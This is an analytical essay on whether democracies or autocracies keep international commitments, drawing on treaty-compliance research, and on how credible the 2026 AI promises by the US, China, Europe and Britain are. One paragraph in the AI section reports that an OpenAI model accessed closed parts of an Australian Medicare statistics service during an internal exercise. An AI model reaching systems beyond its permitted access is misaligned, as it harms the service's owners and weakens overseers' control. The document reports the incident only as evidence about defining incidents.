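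Downs and colleagues defined a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If a country would have cut its pollution by 20 per cent anyway and promises a 20 per cent cut, it complies fully, but the treaty has changed nothing. If another country would have cut nothing, promises 20 per cent and manages 15, it has broken its promise, but the treaty may have done much more good.

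Downs and colleagues also modelled two countries that would each charge 100 per cent tariffs without an agreement. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if each side expects a breach to bring two rounds of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they illustrate why compliance with shallow treaties is weak evidence that governments would comply with demanding ones.

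### Did an IMF rule change anyone's behaviour?

Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments to foreigners for things like imports. Political scientists have argued for two decades over how much of these countries' good record of keeping this promise is due to the treaty. Members decide when to accept the obligation and can't formally withdraw their acceptance. The IMF doesn't directly reward those that accept or punish those that don't.

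Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that countries that had accepted the rule were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than countries that had not, after controlling for economic conditions. She argued that accepting the rule put a government's reputation at stake.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26 per cent of the yearly observations, compared with 76 per cent for other countries. But among countries that went on to sign, the share with restrictions had already fallen from 70 to 31 per cent over roughly the four years before signing, partly because the IMF usually urges a country to sign only after it has removed most of its restrictions. Von Stein compared the problem to a drug trial in which people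 decide for themselves whether to take the drug.

Von Stein used a statistical model that estimates the decision to sign and the decision to restrict payments together, to account for influences that can't be measured directly, such as how strongly a government believes in open markets. In the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, having signed made it 13 percentage points less likely to bring them back. After that, having signed made almost no difference. She concluded that signing mostly identified the countries that were ready to comply and did little to constrain them afterwards.

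Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government that expects to suffer for breaking a promise will think harder before making it, so screening may be a sign that the treaty constrains. A government may also lift its restrictions early because it is about to sign, in which case the treaty is partly responsible for the change. Simmons and Hopkins also raised statistical objections, and attributed much of the gap between the two studies' estimates to how each accounted for the time since a country's last restriction.

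For their own estimate, Simmons and Hopkins paired more than 40 countries that signed with similar countries that didn't, so that both countries in each pair had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, although the plausible range was 4 to 43 points. Matching accounts only for differences that researchers have measured, so an unmeasured difference in political will could still explain part of the result.

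Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, concluded that both sides were partly right. Their model allows for hidden differences between countries but makes less rigid assumptions about them than von Stein's did. Among signatories, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by an average of 5.9 percentage points, and the effect lasted about ten years. Among countries that hadn't signed, it would have reduced the chance by an estimated 10.5 points, which suggests that they stayed out partly because they would have had to change more.

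The estimates therefore range from about 6 to 27 points, compared with a gap of 50 points in the raw data. Even at the highest estimate, nearly half of the signatories' better record comes from the kind of countries they were. The same caution applies to any comparison of democracies and autocracies that counts only broken promises.

### Who fights for their allies?

Alliances have the longest record, and keeping an alliance promise can mean going to war. Kurt Taylor Gaubatz (1996) found that alliances between democracies lasted longer than other alliances. But an alliance can survive for decades because no member ever needs help, so its length doesn't show what the allies would do in a war.

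Two later studies of wars reached opposite conclusions. Brett Ashley Leeds (2003) examined wars between 1816 and 1944 in which the terms of an alliance required a member to act. Members kept their promises about three-quarters of the time, and democracies were less likely than other states to break them. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch (2004) found that democracies were less likely to fight alongside their allies. They argued that majorities in a democracy shift, so a government may have little interest in fighting for an ally its predecessors chose.

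In *Careful Commitments*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015) traced much of this disagreement to what each study counted. Leeds left out wars that a treaty didn't cover. In their main analysis, Gartzke and Gleditsch looked at whether members of a defence pact joined any war that an ally was fighting, whatever the treaty said. For example, the United States limited its duties under a 1954 treaty for south-east Asia to cases of communist aggression, so that it wouldn't have to defend Pakistan, another member, against India. When India and Pakistan went to war in 1965, the United States stayed out without breaking its promise to its ally.

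A hypothetical example shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose a democracy's allies fight ten wars, its treaties cover four of them, and it joins those four. It has kept every promise but joined only 40 per cent of the wars. An autocracy's allies also fight ten wars, but its treaties cover all ten, and it joins seven. It has broken three promises but joined 70 per cent of the wars. A government choosing between these two partners might reasonably prefer the autocracy.

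Chiba and colleagues then tested whether democracies promise less, using 536 alliances formed between 1815 and 2003. About a third of these required members only to consult one another in a crisis. The predicted chance that an alliance required only consultation was 20 per cent if none of its founding members was a democracy, 35 per cent if half were, and 55 per cent if all were. These figures take account of the threats members faced, how similar their interests were, and whether any of them was already at war. Among the 260 alliances that required members to defend each other, those between democracies were also more likely to limit that duty to particular circumstances.

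Britain and France made a promise of this kind in 1912. They agreed to consult if war threatened, and their military staffs planned to fight together, but the two governments stated in writing that neither was bound to fight. In early August 1914, with Germany about to attack, the French ambassador in London still didn't know whether Britain would fight.

Chiba and colleagues explain the pattern by audience costs, arguing that democratic leaders are careful about what they promise because they expect voters to punish them for breaking a promise. Veto players could have the same effect, since a legislature that must approve a treaty may insist on loopholes. In either case, democracies' good record in wartime comes partly from the treaties they chose to sign. That record may also be less certain than Leeds's 2003 study suggests. An unpublished paper she wrote with Jennifer Gigliotti-Labay that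 year, using an unfinished update of the data, found no significant link between democracy and broken alliances.

Gartzke and Gleditsch's argument about shifting majorities implies that democracies should drop alliances when new groups come to power. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) tested this in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, using alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. When a new leader depended on different groups in society from the previous leader, autocracies were more likely to end an alliance before its agreed date, but democracies were not.

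This is some of the best evidence that democratic promises outlast the leaders who make them, but it may not apply beyond alliances. Alliances often have support from all the main parties, which the Paris Agreement never had in the United States. The data also end in 2001, before American politics became as polarised as it is now. In their study of withdrawals, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that democracies leave international organisations more often than other states do.

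### Trade disputes

Complaints at GATT and the WTO are a poor way to compare how well democracies and autocracies keep their promises, because most of the governments accused under GATT were rich democracies. These countries traded the most, so other members had the most to gain by filing complaints against them. Rickard also found that some democracies broke the rules several times as often as others, which is another reason not to treat democracies as a single group.

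Marc Busch and Eric Reinhardt studied how much accused governments conceded in these disputes. They found that most disputes ended before a panel of judges ruled, so the published rulings leave out much of what governments conceded. They also found that rich countries got more from their complaints than poor ones, especially under the WTO. An accused government's compliance therefore depends partly on who is complaining, which means that F, the loss abroad, varies from one partner to another even when the government's institutions at home stay the same.

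China, which joined the WTO in 2001, has the most WTO cases of any autocracy. The legal scholar Timothy Webster (2014) described its record as "paper compliance". China usually changed the measures that the WTO had condemned, but the changes didn't always open the market. In 2012, a WTO panel ruled against Chinese restrictions on foreign companies that process card payments. China rewrote its rules but didn't license a foreign card company to clear domestic payments until 2020, when it approved American Express. Researchers who checked only whether China had amended its regulations would count this as compliance.

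### Environmental pledges and environmental results

Democracies make more environmental promises than autocracies. Neumayer (2002), in *Do Democracies Exhibit Stronger International Environmental Commitment?*, found that democracies sign and ratify more environmental treaties, join more environmental organisations and protect a larger share of their land. They are also better at submitting the reports required by the main treaty on trade in endangered species. The results held for four measures of democracy and when Neumayer left out rich countries.

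Filing a report on time is an easy form of compliance. Neumayer noted that the evidence linking democracy to environmental results was much weaker. Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer (2009) studied 185 countries from 1990 to 2004 and found that democracies made stronger political commitments on climate change, such as ratifying treaties, but that the effect of democracy on emissions was ambiguous.

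One likely reason is that a government can ratify a treaty by itself, but emissions depend on what millions of drivers, farmers and companies do. Voters may also like a climate pledge but object to the fuel tax that would help fulfil it, so a government can lose support by keeping a promise that was popular when it was made.

A list of which governments complied with a treaty can mislead if their promises differed in depth. Under the Kyoto Protocol, Russia's increasingly autocratic government met its target and Canada, a democracy, didn't, but Russia's target had no depth. Russia promised to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level. Its industry had collapsed along with the Soviet Union, so its emissions were already far below that level before it ratified the protocol in 2004, and it met the target with no effort. Canada promised to cut emissions by 6 per cent, which would have required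 real changes. Its emissions rose instead, and it withdrew.

### A treaty on women's rights

Research on human rights treaties has often found that they work best where people can use courts, elections and campaigns to hold a government to them. But Hill and Watson (2019), in *Democracy and Compliance with Human Rights Treaties*, pointed out that many of these treaties protect free speech, fair elections and other rights that are part of the definition of democracy. A country that violated those rights badly enough would no longer count as a democracy, so democracies are bound to appear to comply well.

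Hill and Watson studied the United Nations' 1979 convention on discrimination against women because complying with it isn't part of what makes a country democratic. A country can hold free elections and still treat women unequally in marriage, inheritance or work. They built a new measure of women's rights and used models that let the treaty's effect vary between countries. Some theories predict that such a treaty works best in full democracies, and others predict the same for partial ones. Hill and Watson found support for neither, and concluded that this treaty's effectiveness doesn't depend on democracy.

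This seems to conflict with Lupu's finding that legislative veto players make human rights treaties more effective. Both results may hold, because vetoes protect existing rights better than they help reform, and keeping this promise can require rewriting old laws on marriage and property.

The convention's membership also shows that selection can work in either direction. The IMF's rule attracted countries that were ready to keep it, but the women's convention has members that openly declined to accept much of it. Saudi Arabia joined in 2000 but said that it wasn't bound by any term that conflicted with Islamic law. The United States signed in 1980 and has never ratified. Chiba and colleagues suggest that governments are slower to join human rights treaties when they expect people at home to enforce them. If so, comparing members will make autocracies look worse than they would if every government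 had promised only what it meant to keep.

### When an autocrat's colleagues can remove him

Autocrats don't face competitive elections, but some can still lose their jobs. Jessica Weeks (2008) argued that an autocrat can face audience costs under three conditions. Other powerful people, such as party leaders or generals, must be able to work together to remove the leader, and they must dislike it when the leader backs down. Foreigners must also be able to see that removal is a real danger.

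The Soviet Union after Stalin met the first condition. In October 1964 Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues voted him out of office, and their complaints included the risks he had taken in Cuba two years earlier. A dictator such as Saddam Hussein, who appointed the people around him and had the secret police watch them, had much less to fear from such a vote.

Weeks tested the argument on military disputes from 1946 to 1999 by measuring how often the target of a state's action responded with force. If targets believe a threat, they should resist less. Targets resisted most single-party and military governments about as rarely as they resisted democracies, but they were more likely to resist dictators who ruled through personal control. Weeks concluded that the usual contrast between democracies and autocracies had hidden large differences among autocracies.

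The data behind this result have a serious problem. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser (2012) pointed out that many disputes in the standard dataset, such as a coastguard seizing a fishing boat, involved no demand or threat. When they used data on real demands backed by threats, they found that democracies were no more successful than autocracies. This weakens the older evidence that democracies' threats are especially credible. It also weakens Weeks's evidence about which autocracies are credible, because she relied on the same kind of data.

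Both studies are about threats, and party leaders who would remove a colleague for weakness in a crisis may not object if he breaks a treaty. Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez (2014) studied cooperation more directly, using records of events between states from 1990 to 2004. They found that single-party governments cooperated more than military or personal dictatorships, and attributed this to single-party leaders being more accountable to others, less free to change policy on their own and easier for outsiders to read. But frequent cooperation doesn't necessarily mean that a country keeps its promises.

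Whether an autocrat keeps a trade agreement depends partly on what the people who could remove the autocrat want. If they own companies that export to the treaty partner's market, the leader's loss at home from breaking the agreement (E) may be higher than in a democracy where few voters follow trade. If they own companies that compete with imports, E may be negative, meaning the leader gains at home by breaking the agreement.

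### How much does a long reign help?

An autocrat may also still be in power in 20 years, while a democratic leader will almost certainly be out of office. That ought to make the autocrat care more about the future benefits of keeping a promise, but the promise may depend heavily on that one person.

A democracy can change leaders more often than an autocracy and still keep its agreements longer if its new leaders are less likely to drop them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a democracy has a 20 per cent chance of getting a new leader each year, and a new leader has a 10 per cent chance of dropping a particular agreement. The agreement then has a 2 per cent chance of ending each year. In an autocracy, the yearly chance of a new leader is only 8 per cent, but a new leader has a 40 per cent chance of dropping the agreement, so the yearly risk is 3.2 per cent. The agreement would have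 a 67 per cent chance of surviving 20 years in the democracy and a 52 per cent chance in the autocracy. Leeds and colleagues' finding that changes in a leader's supporters threaten autocracies' alliances more than democracies' fits this pattern.

The calculation leaves out leaders who change their minds. In 1971 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, signed a 15-year treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union. Few people in Egypt were in a position to stop him when he expelled most of the Soviet military advisers the following year and had parliament cancel the treaty in 1976.

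A leader's tenure can also lengthen as his colleagues lose power over him. In 2018 China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency, so Xi Jinping can now stay in office long enough to answer for promises that take years to come due. But the change was also a sign that other party leaders had become less able to restrain him, which makes them less likely to impose audience costs of the kind Weeks described.

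### Leaders who choose their constraints

In a 2020 review of this research, Susan Hyde and Elizabeth Saunders proposed a way to reconcile the findings. Institutions set the starting level of constraint that every leader faces from audiences at home, and this level is usually higher in democracies. Leaders can then raise or lower it to some extent.

Jessica Chen Weiss's work on nationalist protests in China describes how an autocracy can limit its own options in a dispute. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the government let angry crowds gather outside American diplomatic buildings. Because protests can turn against an autocracy, allowing them made it harder for Chinese leaders to back down. In 2001, when an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, the government prevented protests and kept more room to compromise.

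Democratic leaders can lower their constraints by making secret agreements, avoiding a vote in the legislature or relying on supporters who will forgive a breach. Hyde and Saunders still thought that the type of government mattered, because it affects how easily leaders can raise or lower their constraints and what they risk by doing so. For example, an autocrat who encourages protests could lose control of them, and the press could expose a democratic leader's secret agreement.

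This argument fits the mixed record better than a simple ranking of democracies and autocracies, but it is harder to test because leaders can adjust their constraints, so almost any outcome is compatible with it. It implies that foreign governments should look at what a leader has done to bind themselves to a particular promise. The survey by Takei and colleagues suggests that ordinary people may already think this way, since a foreign country's type of government made no significant difference to their answers.

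### Soviet treaties with and without inspectors

An autocracy can also make its promises more credible by letting foreigners check them. Soviet leaders refused such checks for most of the Cold War, and they kept military information even from their own officials. During arms talks with the United States that began in 1969, a Soviet general reportedly asked American negotiators not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the civilians on his own delegation.

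The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which has no inspection system, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed the deaths on bad meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

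Soviet leaders also broke a promise even though outsiders could check it from space. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defence didn't allow one. Soviet officials insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space, but admitted the violation in 1989. Detection gave the United States a specific violation to complain about, and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to dismantle the radar.

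The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed far more checking. Each side could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, and American inspectors kept a permanent post outside the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

The Soviet biological weapons programme continued throughout the reforms that Mikhail Gorbachev began in the late 1980s, even though those reforms made the whole country more open. The same government was destroying missiles in front of American inspectors and secretly developing germ weapons that nobody could inspect, so the type of government alone can't explain the difference in compliance between the two treaties. Inspection is a plausible explanation, but missiles are also much easier to count than germs, and Gorbachev may have had less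 use for the missiles.

The later history of the missile treaty supports the same conclusion. Its inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Even if inspections had continued, inspectors at declared sites might have missed the new missile. Inspection can also pose security risks that rule it out altogether.

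### Would Americans believe a Chinese assurance?

A threat works only if the other side believes that giving in will end the matter. A government that expects new demands after every concession may as well resist the first one. So a country making a threat also has to make a credible promise of restraint, known as an assurance.

Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro (2021) tested what makes such an assurance believable. They asked Americans to imagine a crisis over the islands in the East China Sea that Japan controls and China claims. In the scenario, China threatened the United States but promised peace if the United States conceded. Some respondents also read that China had broken its commitments in an earlier, separate dispute. These respondents rated the new assurance about 0.3 points less credible on a five-point scale. The experiment also varied how powerful China was, but this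 didn't significantly change the effect of its record.

The respondents who read about broken commitments also read about more aggressive behaviour by China, so they may have been reacting to the aggression rather than the broken commitments. The experiment also does not show whether Americans would have placed more trust in a democracy with the same record.

Real assurances are often vaguer than the one in the experiment, which makes it harder to hold a government to them. In September 2015 Xi Jinping said at the White House, alongside President Obama, that China did not intend to militarise the disputed Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. By 2018 American officials were reporting that China had placed anti-ship missiles there. China replied that the deployments were defensive and that it had a right to make them on its own territory.

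## What stands behind the promises governments have made about advanced AI?

Governments made several promises about advanced AI in the autumn of 2026, nearly all in forms that a leader can abandon without anyone else's approval. The table lists them alongside a 2024 treaty and a British proposal that other countries have not yet accepted.

| Promise | Who made it | Legal form | Who can undo it | What outsiders can see |
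|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi | Political pledge | Either leader | A short summary from each government |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Trump and Xi, by the American account | No joint text | Either leader | An American minister's description and a more general Chinese statement |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Political pledge | Each signatory, for itself | The pledge and who signed it |
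| Council of Europe convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024 | More than a dozen states and the EU | Treaty, binding only on those that ratify it | Any party, with about three months' notice | The treaty, each ratification and periodic reports |
| Manchester Compact, proposed November 2026 | Britain has proposed it | None yet | Nobody is committed yet | Britain's outline |

### One agreement, two texts

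American and Chinese officials held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024 but had not held another more than two years later, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed to resume the dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and a Chinese spokesman confirmed this when asked at a press briefing, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Both governments described a relationship of "strategic stability" in their accounts of the summit, but Liu compared the accounts in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* (2026) and concluded that the two sides meant different things by the phrase.

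In September, Chinese and US officials discussed AI during trade talks (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026), and Xi then visited Washington. On the last day of the visit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement (*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, 2026). Late that night, the White House announced a dialogue and an incident channel in a fact sheet (*President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*, 2026).

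According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the American version creates a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November 2026. It also says that both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese version is the seventh of eight items in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), between drug enforcement and the loan of two pandas to a zoo in Atlanta. It calls the same body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", schedules the next exchange for November, and doesn't use the term "super intelligence".

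The two versions agree on the main points, to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for incidents, but neither defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments still hadn't explained who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

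A recent case shows why the definition matters. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into closed parts of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If the service had been Chinese, American officials could have argued that the breach was too minor to report, while Chinese officials could have called it an attack.

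Vagueness lowers q, the chance that others discover a broken promise, because they must both learn what happened and be able to show that the promise covered it. Suppose a government would gain 5 by hiding an incident and lose 20 if it were caught breaking its word, and the other side has a 60 per cent chance of learning about the incident. If the promise clearly covers such incidents, the expected loss from hiding one is 12, which exceeds the gain, so the government sends the alert. If there is only a 25 per cent chance that anyone could show the promise applied, q falls to 15 per cent and the expected loss to 3, which is less than the gain, so the government keeps quiet.

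The United States and the Soviet Union were more exact in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. AI incidents are harder to define than nuclear explosions, but the governments could at least list some examples.

A communication channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. The September statements included a promise to improve crisis communication between the armed forces, but the two militaries still had to sign the memorandum, according to the Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

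### Did the November dialogue take place?

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that it did. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, linked the dialogue to Trump and Xi's upcoming meeting in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later neither government had announced a date for a separate session.

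The leaders met on 19 November. In the full Chinese account, Xi calls for closer communication on AI risks, and Trump lists "super intelligence" with farm goods and energy as areas for more cooperation. The account doesn't mention a session of the dialogue or the incident channel. The two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) also mentions. Bessent described the results on American television the next day, and the reports of that interview don't mention a session either.

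Officials may have met quietly. Either government could also count the leaders' conversation as the exchange, since the September texts don't specify who must attend or what they must discuss. The November deadline was the most precise part of the agreement, but an outsider still can't show that anyone missed it.

The dialogue could also end over something unrelated to AI. In August 2022, China cancelled military, climate and other talks with the United States after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan. In the Shenzhen account, Xi's warning to Trump about Taiwan comes shortly before the sentence on AI.

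### Which military decisions need a human?

Bessent presented an understanding about military AI as one of the main achievements of the Shenzhen trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in at least two ways: that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

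These are very different promises. Suppose a general orders an air campaign, and an AI system then selects and attacks 500 targets by itself. This satisfies the second version, because a human launched the operation, but it violates the first, because nobody was involved in the 500 decisions that followed. If an officer approves all 500 targets in an hour, spending about seven seconds on each, a government could claim to have kept both versions, although the officer would have had little time to question the system's choices.

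The Chinese account is broader still. In it, Xi proposed that the two countries ensure AI always remains under human control. He didn't mention military decisions, and the account doesn't list his proposal among the things the countries agreed on. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

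Xi had made a narrower promise in November 2024, when he and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was also only a political pledge, but both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting, so other countries could quote it to either government. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more weapons, but China has not published the promise that Bessent described.

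Of the promises in the table, the Shenzhen understanding is the clearest example of one too vague to break. A government could delegate a great deal to machines and still point to a human somewhere in the process. Outsiders would struggle to check even a clear version, because the difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a software setting, and inspecting the software could reveal how to defeat the drone. This is a severe form of the problem Coe and Vaynman identified in arms control.

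### The Paris Call and the Council of Europe's convention

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. So did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to have outsiders test AI systems "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

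Having companies as signatories helps because they run the models and usually hear about a failure first. But the phrase "where appropriate" lets each signatory decide whether a test was necessary, so a company that never allowed one could argue that none had been appropriate. The promise to share alerts is slightly harder to evade, because a signatory that hid a serious accident would be embarrassed if it came out.

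The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only binding promise in the table. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature in September 2024, and Canada and Japan signed the following February. It takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. A year after it opened, it had more than a dozen signatures and no ratifications.

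Signing was easy because governments didn't need a vote at home, but signing alone commits them to very little. The Biden administration signed four months before it left office, and its successor has very different views on AI rules.

Ratification would also change less than readers might expect from a binding treaty. The convention requires each party to adopt or maintain "appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people use AI. A government could therefore decide that its existing laws were enough. The convention covers public authorities fully, but lets each party choose how to deal with risks from private companies. Parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security, and it doesn't cover national defence, so training a dangerous model for military use would fall outside it.

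Some of the treaty's duties are specific enough that one could tell if a party broke them. Parties must report on what they have done, first within two years of joining and then at intervals, and they must have a domestic body to oversee compliance. These duties produce reports that outsiders can read, which the understandings between the United States and China don't.

### What an American president can promise alone

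Trump could make both promises to Xi without a vote, and he can drop them the same way. His administration has also limited how far they might be expanded. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Trump had agreed to the alert system in September but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he rejected global regulation of AI on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen.

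The domestic rules behind an American promise can disappear as quickly as the promise. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order requiring companies to tell the government when they trained very powerful models and to share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it within hours of returning to office in January 2025. Any foreign government that had relied on the order as evidence of American policy had only Trump's campaign promises as warning.

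A statute would last longer. Congress has legislated on a narrow part of the subject, stating in a defence act of December 2024 that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. It has not done the same for other weapons, so a president who abandoned the Shenzhen understanding would face no legal obstacle where those are concerned. Even for nuclear weapons, the act is only a statement of policy.

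Congress would also have to legislate before the United States could promise much about private companies. Suppose the United States agreed with China that neither country would allow the release of models above some level of danger. It could keep that promise only if the government had the power to stop a company from releasing such a model. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in 2026 under which officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under a law like that, a judge who thought the danger was real but not imminent could put the United States in breach of the agreement.

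Pending bills, including a proposal from the progressive legislators Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which will have more Democrats after the November elections. The president can still veto what it passes. A majority in one house can take less ambitious steps, such as holding hearings, making officials testify and refusing to agree to a budget.

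Congressional hearings could be useful to foreign governments, since Bessent has so far explained the Shenzhen understanding mainly in interviews. Congress may not receive the details automatically, because the reporting law exempts nonbinding military agreements. If the Pentagon put the understanding in writing, the public might never see the document.

### Who could hold Xi to his word?

China's 1990 law on treaty procedure sets stricter rules for leaving a treaty than American practice does. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, must approve the most important treaties, including any that conflict with existing Chinese law. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve many lesser agreements. Withdrawal follows the same procedure as joining, so Xi Jinping formally needs the Standing Committee's approval to leave a major treaty.

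The protection is much weaker in practice, because the Communist Party leads both bodies and settles major foreign policy before they vote. The legislature is very unlikely to refuse Xi. The leadership can still use the procedure to avoid ratifying a treaty it has signed. China signed the main international treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but has never ratified it.

None of this procedure seems to apply to the two understandings of 2026, which are not treaties. They depend on Xi and on senior colleagues who have become less able to restrain him. Xi's long tenure does have one advantage for Washington, since he made the promise and will probably still be in charge when Trump leaves office in 2029.

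Foreign governments can learn more about China's policy than about its practice from its official statements. The Party's Central Committee called in July 2024 for a system to oversee AI safety, and what Xi said in Shenzhen is consistent with that. It would be an early warning if later Party documents dropped the language about human control, though keeping it wouldn't show what Chinese weapons designers were doing. The Associated Press described China's one-page statement on the September summit as light on details, and Chinese journalists and legislators can't demand more.

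### Europe changes its timetable

The European Union has gone further than the others by putting its AI rules in a law with fines. That law, the AI Act, is not a promise to other governments, but the EU would rely on it to carry out the Council of Europe's convention. Changing the Act takes a proposal from the European Commission, a majority in the European Parliament, and the support of at least 15 of the 27 member governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Blocking a change normally takes at least four member governments representing more than 35 per cent of the population. Germany, France and Italy together have enough people but would still need a fourth government.

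The EU has already postponed part of the law, even though having so many veto players ought to make it hard to change. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the Parliament and the member governments agreed before the deadline. Most of these rules now start in December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as machinery start in August 2028.

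The number of veto players made little difference, as Tsebelis's argument would predict, because enough governments and members of the Parliament wanted the delay. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and industry had asked for more time. The powers to supervise the developers of general-purpose models, which matter more for advanced AI, still took effect on 2 August 2026 as originally planned.

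The same structure makes the EU slow to take on new international commitments. The Parliament must consent to most important treaties, and if a treaty also covers matters that member states control, every one of them may have to ratify it. Once they all have, no single prime minister can withdraw the whole EU from the treaty.

### Britain puts the compact before the bill

British ministers could probably pass an AI law faster than any of these governments, but they haven't introduced one. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to regulate the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim in softer language. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international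 principles should come first.

Burnham set out those principles on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, which are missing from the Paris Call. But it works by consensus, and Stan reports that the United States has asked the group not to govern AI. Burnham may therefore have to choose between a compact that the United States will sign and one with duties specific enough for a government to breach.

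Burnham's decision to negotiate before passing a law carries a risk for Britain's partners. If other countries agree to independent checks, Britain will still need a law to make companies submit to them, and a later government could delay that law as this one has delayed its bill. Passing the bill first would show other governments that Britain could keep its side of the compact. But a British law might drive some work abroad if no other country had similar rules, which is a reasonable argument for negotiating first.

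### How well have governments kept earlier AI pledges?

The most systematic records of compliance with summit pledges come from the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto. After each summit of the G7, a club of seven rich democracies in which the EU also takes part, the group selects a sample of the commitments the leaders made. Its analysts, many of them students, then search for what each member did before the next summit. They give 1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failure. The average score, s, becomes a percentage:

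50(s + 1)

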